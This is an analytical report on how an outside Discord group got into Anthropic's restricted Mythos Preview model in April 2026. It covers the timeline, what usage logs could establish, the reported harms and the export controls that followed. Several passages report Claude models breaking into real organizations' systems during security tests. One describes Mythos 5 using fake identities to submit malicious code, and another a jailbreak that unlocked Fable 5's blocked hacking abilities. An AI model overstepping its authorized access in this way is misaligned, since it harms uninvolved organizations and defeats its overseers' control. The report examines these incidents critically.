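Techopedia noted that Anthropic had not said when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data. Hawley wrote in *Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI Reportedly Accessed by Unauthorized Group Days After Launch* that the company had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access, how the group got in, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

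Anthropic's statements do not support the claim that the group only built websites and the like. The company said it found no effect on its own systems, but that does not mean it checked what the group did and found it harmless. Both of its assurances could still be true if a member had asked Mythos Preview for a way to break into another company.

### How long the group had access

Bloomberg published its story at 9:41 p.m. UTC on April 21, fourteen days after Anthropic announced the model. Many accounts therefore say access lasted two weeks, including *Anthropic’s most dangerous AI model just fell into the wrong hands* (Weatherbed, 2026), a news story for The Verge. That figure is reasonable, but it depends on two dates that are both a little uncertain.

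The evidence for the first date, April 7, is mainly the source's account, and the exact date of the live demonstration is not public. Bloomberg's story includes Anthropic's reply, so the company knew of the claim before publication and could have closed the account by then. In that case, access lasted slightly less than fourteen days.

Access could also have lasted longer. On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune that the group "still has access". The article attributes this to Bloomberg, and Anthropic had not immediately answered Fortune's questions, so the claim seems to repeat what Bloomberg knew on April 21 and is poor evidence that the account worked for another two days. Leaving the account active that long would have been a remarkable lapse. Even if Anthropic needed time to identify the account, it could have suspended every vendor's access to Mythos Preview in the meantime,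 although this would have interrupted some legitimate testing.

Bloomberg reported that the group used the model regularly, which could mean a few dozen prompts or many thousands. Knowing exactly how long the group had access would not show how much it used the model.

Some retellings contain mistakes. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026), a commentary that Fortune published on April 24, dates the access to February, "the same day of its debut", but the model debuted on April 7. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, which may explain the confusion. The February date would make the access last more than seven weeks instead of two.

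Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) dates both the launch and the first access to April 10, and changes Bloomberg's description of regular use to "ongoing daily access". Techopedia wrote that only a week had passed since Anthropic released the model to selected organizations. Neither account gives evidence for its different timing, so Bloomberg's dates are the ones to use.

### Who discovered the access

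Anthropic appears to have learned of the access from Bloomberg. Hart (2026) wrote in The Verge article *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that a reporter, not Anthropic, had uncovered the breach. Anthropic's own wording also suggests this, since the company said it was investigating "a report" and did not claim to have noticed anything itself. If Anthropic had caught the intruders, it would probably have said so, because that would have made the episode much less embarrassing.

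The working demonstration is further evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because security teams sometimes leave an intruder's access open for a while to learn more about them. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic did this, and it would have been risky with a model the company considered too dangerous to release.

In June, however, The Verge wrote that Anthropic had discovered the breach after two weeks and cut off access. No known statement from Anthropic supports this. The Verge's April news story doesn't mention Anthropic discovering the breach or the access ending. *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed*, a Yellow.com article, makes a similar claim in its headline, but its text credits Bloomberg with first reporting the breach and gives no source for Anthropic noticing it.

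The Verge may have learned something new by June without explaining where it came from, but the writer more likely compressed the story. Anthropic did find out after about two weeks, when a journalist asked about it, and "discovered" is a natural but misleading word for that. The Verge's statement that Anthropic cut off access is probably true, since Anthropic had good reason to do so once it knew. But this is an inference, and no date for the cutoff is public.

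### Whether Anthropic could have noticed earlier

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that Anthropic was able to "log and track model use", which should have allowed it to stop unauthorized use, especially during such a limited rollout. Olejnik also called the episode an "entirely imaginable" kind of failure that the security industry had dealt with routinely for 20 years. Hart concluded that Anthropic had not been monitoring closely enough, and that it should have been on guard because the Mercor breach was already public.

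The small size of the rollout is the strongest support for this argument. Around 50 organizations were supposed to have Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could have kept a list of approved accounts and set an alert for any request from an account not on it. The alert would have worked whether the user asked for a website or an exploit.

In Anthropic's defense, the group used a genuine account and apparently sent ordinary prompts, which classifiers designed to detect cybersecurity work were unlikely to flag. If the contractor's staff were already testing the model, a few more conversations from the same vendor environment would have been hard to distinguish from permitted work.

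The strength of this defense depends on whether the contractor had clearance for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If the contractor did not, every request for the model from that environment was unusual, and two weeks is a long time to miss them. If it did, Anthropic would have had to notice subtler signs, such as one account in use from several distant places at once. Even those signs could have been missing if the members connected through the contractor's computers, because all the traffic would then have appeared to come from one place.

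There might also have been earlier warnings. The group reportedly tried several ways to get in before one worked. If those attempts included guesses at the model's location, the wrong guesses may have left records of requests for nonexistent models. One such request could easily be a typing error, but a series of them from one account on the day of a major announcement would be worth investigating.

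Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are policies, and that policies fail. In a longer version of these comments in Security Magazine, he recommended deception, or planting decoys inside a system so that intruders reveal themselves. For example, Anthropic could have set up a fake model with a name that fitted its usual pattern. No authorized user would have had a reason to request it, so anyone who did would have been guessing. Acalvio sells deception technology, so the general recommendation calls for some caution, but the method does suit a group that got in by guessing a location.

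### What usage logs could settle

A provider's usage logs record which account sent which prompts to a model, and when. With complete logs, Anthropic could establish most of what is uncertain about the episode, including the dates of the first and last prompts and whether anyone asked about cybersecurity. It could also check whether the account had opened other unreleased models, as the source claimed.

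Anthropic has shown that it can search such records on a very large scale. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

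Two weeks of prompts from a handful of people would be tiny by comparison, and if the records existed, an employee could probably have read all of them within days. But the missed incident is a reason not to rely too heavily on what Anthropic said in April. The company found no evidence in the first scan because it had not looked at the right transcripts, and it could have made the same mistake on the first day of the Discord investigation.

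Even good logs might not fully show what the group did. If the members shared an account with its holder, Anthropic might have needed the contractor's own records to separate the group's prompts from those of staff doing assigned work. Logs also end with the model's answer, so if a member copied some code and used it elsewhere, Anthropic's records would contain the code but not what the member did with it.

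How long Anthropic kept prompts from the vendor environment is unknown. The company did not announce its 30-day retention rule for models of this class until June. If the same period had applied in April, the earliest prompts would have been kept until May 7, more than two weeks after Bloomberg's report, leaving enough time to save them.

Some customers do not want a provider to keep their prompts. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring in such a system has to catch misuse as it happens, because nobody can read the prompts later. There is no sign that the contractor had such an arrangement in April.

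### The investigation since April

As of early December 2026, no findings from Anthropic's investigation are known to be public. Harris (2026) separated what was known from what was "still being verified" in *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group*, published on May 27, five weeks after the first report.

Nothing published connects the Discord case to the security incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30. Those incidents date back as far as April, and one of the models involved was Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to a misconfiguration in "a third-party evaluation environment", which sounds much like the vendor environment in the Discord case. But they involved Claude models reaching outside computers during tests, not outsiders gaining access to a model.

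These disclosures show that Anthropic sometimes publishes unflattering details about problems at its outside partners, so its silence about the Discord group is a little surprising. It may have disclosed the July incidents because they affected other organizations' systems and it had to notify those organizations. It may also have stayed silent about the Discord group to avoid a public dispute with its contractor or to avoid revealing weaknesses it was still fixing. The silence is therefore weak evidence about what the investigation found.

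Outsiders are unlikely to see the logs soon. US Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not released the logs Casar had requested on the incidents disclosed in July. There is no known similar request about the Discord group.

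## Whether any harm was reported

No harm from the group's use of Mythos Preview is publicly known. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an arrest, a criminal charge, an FBI case or a finished official investigation. The press has named no victim and reported no lawsuit over the access, though it could easily have missed a small lawsuit or a victim who kept quiet. The class actions that Tom's Hardware mentions are against Mercor, over Mercor's own data breach.

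The lack of reported harm is more reassuring about some kinds of harm than others. A large theft or a crashed hospital network would probably have made the news by now, but a member could have found a valuable software flaw and kept it secret without anyone noticing.

### Attacks on computer systems

If the source was right that nobody sent a cybersecurity prompt, the group did not use the model to attack anyone. If it did attack someone, the victims would have most of the evidence, such as strange logins, missing data or a ransom demand. Even a victim who noticed an attack would have trouble connecting it to Mythos Preview, because an exploit's code doesn't necessarily show which model wrote it. Anthropic's usage logs might reveal the connection, but only if someone compared them with the victim's records.

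Nothing published connects the Discord group to the breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Vercel confirmed the breach around April 19, while the group reportedly still had access to Mythos Preview. PiunikaWeb's *Vercel CEO blames AI for accelerating internal data breach* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive believed AI had helped the intruders, who "moved with surprising velocity". The article notes that recent attention to models like Mythos made this idea sound less far-fetched, but that no public evidence tied any particular model to the breach. Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It’s Not Involved* gives a more ordinary explanation, tracing the intrusion to a compromise at an outside service.

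Some later news about Mythos models and hacking is easy to confuse with this case. In June, a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026), this happened in a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

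The Discord group was not involved in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which Anthropic's own models broke into three organizations' real systems during security tests. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes another July test, in which Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub. The group was not involved in that test either.

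The July disclosure does, however, offer some evidence about how often victims notice an attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic found the incidents only because a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its own records. Two organizations are a tiny sample, but they show that a lack of complaints is fairly weak evidence that there were no victims.

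### Finding or selling zero-day vulnerabilities

A person can look for zero-day vulnerabilities without touching anyone else's computer. Much important software is open source, so a member could have given Mythos Preview a copy of the code and asked it to find a flaw. This would have left nothing for a victim to notice, and the only record outside the member's own computer might have been in Anthropic's or the contractor's logs.

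A sale of a zero-day would also be hard to detect. The flaw is worth most while nobody can fix it, so buyer and seller both have a reason to keep quiet. The first public sign might be an attack months later that used the flaw, and investigators would then have to work out where the attacker had learned of it. Nobody has reported that the group found, used or sold a zero-day.

Usage and billing records would help rule out a large search, since a search like Anthropic's on OpenBSD would leave a noticeably larger bill on an evaluator's account than making a few websites would. But a member who searched a single piece of software for vulnerabilities and found one early might have used the model no more than someone building a web page.

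Any flaws that members found have probably become less valuable since April. Glasswing partners were searching widely used software with the same model and may well have found some of the same flaws. A flaw in an obscure program that no partner examined could still be useful to an attacker today.

### Sharing access or copying the model's behavior

The only published figure for the group's size is in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin issued on April 28 by California's state cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC. Citing publicly available reporting, the center said that three people had gained unauthorized access. It did not identify the report it relied on. The figure is consistent with Bloomberg's "handful" but does not independently confirm it.

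Some accounts suggest that access spread much further. The pseudonymous blogger Black & White Path wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Breached* that the model had been circulating in private Discord channels for weeks. Bloomberg described one channel and about two weeks of use, and the blogger gave no evidence of more channels or longer use. The post also misnames the US Treasury secretary.

If members shared the account, the logs might contain conversations from distant places or in several languages. Closing the account would have shut out everyone who relied on it, so the lasting risk would come from answers they had saved, such as a working exploit.

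Someone could also use saved answers to copy the model's abilities through distillation. The clearest sign would be an unusually high volume of systematic prompts on varied tasks, and no one has reported such prompts from this group. Examples of simple websites would also do little to help copy the skill that led Anthropic to restrict the model. The members would have needed to request a great many exploits, and they reportedly avoided that kind of request.

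### Exposure of data and the ShinyHunters screenshots

Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity reached beyond the vendor environment. *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, the news aggregator Particle's summary of AFP's reporting, adds that this environment was separate from the systems Anthropic used for paying customers. If so, the group's access would not have given it a direct route to customers' conversations.

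Anthropic did not say in its statement what the members could see inside the vendor environment. Evaluators may keep test questions, results and notes about unreleased models there, and some of that could be confidential even if it contains no customer data. Bloomberg's source mentioned that the group used models but did not mention that it took files. Stolen files might later appear for sale or in an extortion demand, as Mercor's reportedly did. A company that finds personal information among stolen files often has to notify the people affected, but no such notice is known in this case.

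In the days after Bloomberg's story, someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a hacking group known for stealing companies' data, made the much larger claim of having access to internal systems linked to Mythos. The posts included screenshots, which Botcrawl's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Fell Into the Wrong Hands* describes. One appeared to show a panel for managing users, with their names, email addresses and roles. Another looked like a system overview with recent activity and security alerts, and a third seemed to track the model's usage, speed and cost. The last was a broader dashboard with charts, figures for different departments and internal targets.

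If the screenshots were real, outsiders had reached administrative controls for Anthropic's systems or a vendor's, which would be far more serious than unauthorized use of a model. Botcrawl called the images unverified and said someone could have staged them or taken them from an unrelated system. No one is known to have publicly authenticated or directly debunked them.

There are several reasons to doubt the posts about Mythos. One is that someone had used the ShinyHunters name falsely only days before. On April 19, a seller using it offered supposed internal data from Vercel for $2 million. Hackread reported that ShinyHunters denied involvement and warned of imposters. That denial concerned Vercel, so it does not show who wrote the posts about Mythos, but it makes the name on them almost worthless as evidence.

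According to Black & White Path, the Mythos screenshots closely resembled ones from the Vercel leak. The blogger reports that unnamed analysts took this as a sign that hackers had compromised some management tool Anthropic used. It seems more likely that someone reused or imitated the earlier images, though the blog is so unreliable that its claim of a resemblance is weak evidence. The contents Botcrawl describes are also fairly generic. Many companies have dashboards with user lists, charts and alerts, and anyone who can build a simple website can make a convincing fake.

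Even if the images were genuine, they would not show that the Discord group had taken them. Bloomberg's account does not mention ShinyHunters, and the posts, as Botcrawl describes them, do not refer to the Discord group. The ShinyHunters claim had no source whom a reporter could question, no live demonstration and no reply from Anthropic, all of which Bloomberg had. The claim was probably false and should not count as evidence of harm by the Discord group.

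### What official bodies reported

The California bulletin, the most informative official document about the episode, mentions no misuse by the group and no victims. However, it contains little original information. It relies on Reuters' coverage and statements from Anthropic, and it gives the model's release date as April 14 instead of April 7.

The bulletin also says Anthropic reported that it had revoked the unauthorized access and had "no other access control concerns". If this is right, the group's access ended by April 28. But the center did not say when Anthropic revoked the access or make clear where Anthropic had reported doing so.

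The assurance about other concerns is hard to reconcile with the source's claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic may have checked the claim and found it false, or closing the one account may have ended access to all the models. The company may also not have known yet, since the bulletin came out only a week after Bloomberg's report.

Most of the bulletin is general advice for public agencies, such as patching serious flaws faster and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It lists no technical signs of an attack by the group, which the center would probably have included if it had known of any and been free to share them. The center said the incident showed that vendor portals and preview systems are part of the risk when a company shares a powerful model, but did not change its assessment of what the model could do.

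An entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, sounds more alarming. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) refers to "unauthorized access by hackers" and to concern among regulators and financial institutions about possible misuse, but it gives no example of misuse. An AI system generated the entry from news coverage, and the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

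Members of Congress have addressed the July incidents but, as far as is known, not the Discord group. In August, Rep. Casar's office published a letter to Anthropic calling for oversight hearings and a full investigation into how the company's models had broken into other organizations' systems.

### Whether Anthropic had to report the access

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law almost certainly did not apply to the Discord group's access. If it had applied, and Anthropic learned of the access on April 21, the report would have been due by May 6.

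The law counts unauthorized access to a model's weights as such an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. The group reportedly had only hosted access, and nobody has reported an injury. Two other parts of the definition cover the model's own behavior. One is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

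The remaining part covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a member had gotten an exploit from Mythos Preview and used it to steal $5 million from a bank, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the theft, because the damage would have been too small. Even a $2 billion theft might not have counted if a person had directed the attack throughout.

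SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it may not have applied to Mythos Preview. Developers may voluntarily report incidents involving smaller models.

Outsiders also might not know if Anthropic had filed a report. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist could not use that law to obtain one. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but it will combine the reports and remove identifying details. The apparent absence of a filing is therefore almost no evidence about what the group did. Anthropic could have found fairly serious misuse in its logs without having a duty under SB 53 to report it.

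### How much silence proves

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers, which are not estimates of what happened, shows roughly how much the lack of reported harm should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer puts the chance that the group misused the model at 10% before hearing any news about harm. Suppose also that misuse would have an 80% chance of going unreported, and that nobody would report misuse that had not happened.

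Suppose that ten out of 100 groups like this one misuse the model, and that eight of those ten are never reported. The other 90 do nothing wrong, so nobody reports them either. That makes 98 groups with no reported harm, of which eight misused the model. The lack of reports therefore lowers the observer's estimate of the chance of misuse only from 10% to about 8% (8 out of 98).

The result depends heavily on how visible the misuse would be. If only 20% of cases would go unreported, which might be more realistic for a destructive attack on a large company, the absence of reports would lower the chance of misuse from 10% to about 2%. If a member found a zero-day and kept it, the chance of that going unreported might be close to 100%, and the absence of reports would then barely change the estimate.

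The starting estimate matters even more. If 80% of misuse goes unreported, someone who began with a 40% chance of misuse, perhaps because they distrusted the source, would still put it at about 35% after hearing no reports of it. Evidence about the members' motives, such as the source's decision to show a reporter the access, can therefore change the estimate more than months without news of a victim.

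## Whether others got in, and what outside experts concluded

Nobody has published evidence that anyone besides the Discord group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, though some outside experts thought others probably had. These experts had not seen Anthropic's logs and reasoned from Bloomberg's report and their knowledge of how companies lose control of sensitive systems. Their views help in judging how hard it was to get in but are poor evidence of who did. News reports in June of Chinese access to Mythos, which seemed to confirm the experts' worst fears, probably concerned a South Korean company that Anthropic had admitted to Project Glasswing.

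### Lindner's argument about numbers

David Lindner of Contrast Security thought a leak was nearly inevitable because so many people at partner companies had access. He also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each company Anthropic added made it more likely that the wrong person would get in.

Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 people had access and each independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak would be about 95%, but it would fall to about 26% if each person's chance were one in 10,000. Quadrupling the number of people, roughly what happened when Glasswing grew from 50 organizations to 200, would raise that 26% to about 70%. Lindner was right that expansion adds risk, but whether a leak was nearly inevitable depends on how careful each person was, which nobody outside the program knows.

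Lindner went further, saying that if a random Discord forum could get access, the model had "already been breached by China". He offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion. He seems to assume that a government with professional hackers can do anything hobbyists can, and has stronger reasons to try.

That is a good argument that China could have got in. But one of the hobbyists already held a contractor's account, an advantage that skill doesn't guarantee. A spy agency would have had to recruit such a person or steal their credentials. Agencies do both, but it takes time, and Lindner spoke only about two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. An agency might also have failed, or decided that its own hackers could manage without Mythos Preview. Lindner was unsure how much of the model's reputation was marketing.

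Later disclosures make at least the attempt more plausible. In September, Anthropic reported that seven AI labs based in China had used fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys to distill Claude models, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Alibaba's campaign involved 151 million exchanges, but it targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, not a Mythos model. The labs' conduct shows that Anthropic's ban on use from China is easy to evade, but the labs are companies, so it doesn't show that the Chinese government had Mythos Preview.

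Lindner's claim is a reasonable suspicion, but he stated it as a fact. The lack of any public trace counts only slightly against it, because a spy agency that got in would have kept quiet.

### Hüsch on luck and humiliation

Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the British defense think tank RUSI, told Hart that it "does initially seem a bit lucky" that the access had no serious consequences. Luck played a part, because Anthropic did not choose who got in. But the members reportedly avoided hacking partly because they feared detection, so Anthropic's monitoring may have deterred them even though it did not catch them.

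Hüsch also said the episode showed that many people might be able to do the same without much technical skill. She noted that many others would want such a model, some with a lot of money. Probably only people with a suitable account, and anyone they were willing to help, could have done it, but a well-funded buyer could have paid for that help.

Hart added that nobody should expect other intruders to be as restrained as this group. The way the story came out supports this. The public knows about the group because one member went to a reporter, which a criminal or spy would not have done. A harmless group was much more likely to become known than a harmful one, so its behavior is weak evidence of how any others behaved.

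Hüsch's most quoted remark, which RUSI also published on its own website, was that the episode was "really a humiliation" for Anthropic. She meant that the company claims to be both the most advanced and the most responsible developer, yet strangers got into its most restricted model by a simple method. That seems fair, though she also told Hart that no company is ever completely secure. But her judgment is about Anthropic's reputation, and the lapse could have been embarrassing without causing harm.

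### The June export order and the suspicion about China

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no effective way to check its users' nationality.

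The next day, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The report attributed this to one unnamed person. It said it was unclear which organization was involved, how it had got in and how the White House had found out.

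An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is consistent with this. It says that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and that the company understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

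David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also blamed a jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post on X in which Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way to reach the hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. Other reports identified the partner as Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Anthropic argued that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

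Sacks's explanation and the suspicion about China could both be true. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report in which two anonymous White House officials said the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks. Amazon's warning may have prompted an order that some officials already wanted. The Post's account makes Amazon look less responsible for the order, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.

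### A South Korean company with permission

The Post's reporting also suggests who the China-linked group was. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials about roughly 50 more, including a South Korean telecom company that the administration believed had ties to China. Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026) identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier and an investor in Anthropic.

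Anthropic gave SK Telecom access in early June as part of Glasswing's expansion, so SK Telecom had not broken in. Anthropic revoked the access at the White House's request, some days before the export order. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not mentioned China when discussing the jailbreak and the order. That reply was narrower than it sounded, because officials had already objected to one of Anthropic's partners.

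SK Telecom's ties to China look modest. It earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and had seven employees in the country. It still has a stake of about $17 million in a joint venture it set up in 2004 with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. Other companies in its parent group do much more business in China. SK Telecom denied any ties to the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

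Gizmodo concluded that SK Telecom, which the Post had not named, was the group in Semafor's report. This is the best available explanation, because the Post and Semafor both describe an organization that the White House linked to China and that had used Mythos before the order. But no official has confirmed it, and "accessed" is an odd word for an approved customer's use. Semafor's source may have meant another group, or suspected that people in China had gained access through SK Telecom.

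The model was most likely Mythos Preview. Albergotti describes a model that Anthropic launched in April for selected companies, which fits Mythos Preview but not Mythos 5, released in June. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relayed the claim as being about Mythos 5, probably because the order named that model. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) attributed another version to Semafor, in which the group had used the jailbreak that Amazon found. That version would point to Fable 5, but it does not appear in Albergotti's article.

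The order did not name Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access to it. The government began easing the order on June 26, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers on July 1.

Nothing public connects the suspicion about China to the Discord group. Tom's Hardware mentioned the April episode in its report on Sacks's post, but only as an earlier case of Mythos access leaking. The Discord group had apparently lost access by April 28, more than a month before SK Telecom got it, and the two gained access in different ways. The government's suspicion therefore does not confirm Lindner's claim that China had got in by April.

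FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 20% chance that an organization with substantial links to China had meaningful access to Mythos before June 12. It considered SK Telecom's access nearly certain but doubted that the company counted as China-linked. The 20% figure is a judgment, but it seems more sensible than Lindner's certainty.

### Whether restricting the model worked

Critics of Anthropic's approach see the Discord episode as proof that limited access fails in practice, though they don't all draw the same lesson from it. Schappert asked readers to imagine what would have happened if the next people to get in had been criminals. Lindner wanted companies to limit access to vital systems more strictly. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House had opposed an earlier plan to expand Glasswing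 from about 50 organizations to 120, partly over possible misuse. Lindner and the White House both objected to how access was restricted, which doesn't imply that Anthropic should have released the model to everyone.

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director in the Biden White House, described the purpose of the restriction in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Gloster said that many companies in the limited preview had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses, and that the June shutdown would cut short this early window. Gloster was discussing the export order, not the Discord group, but the point applies to both because a few hobbyists' access did not stop the partners from using the model to fix their software. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox are the clearest example.

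The restriction also kept the number of users small. Anthropic described Fable 5, which it released generally with safeguards, as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Had it released Mythos Preview as widely in April, a handful of unauthorized users would have been a minor concern by comparison. This comparison somewhat overstates the restriction's benefit, because the people who get past a barrier are the most determined and may include the most dangerous. Keeping out 99.9% of possible users could therefore remove much less than 99.9% of the risk.

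In a June open letter against the export controls, about 100 security professionals wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good". This weakens both positions, because if attackers could already do much the same with other models, the restriction gave defenders little extra time and the Discord group's access mattered less. However, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which suggests that the extra time was useful, at least against attackers who needed help writing exploits.

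The critics' case would be much stronger if Anthropic's logs showed other outsiders using the model, or if investigators traced a serious attack to a flaw that an intruder had found with it. One intrusion by a hostile government could matter more than any number by hobbyists. The defenders could support their case with a count of the serious flaws that partners fixed before attackers had a comparable model. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker releases a patch and users install it.

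The defenders have the better argument on the public evidence, because partners made real use of the time and no known attack has come from leaked access.
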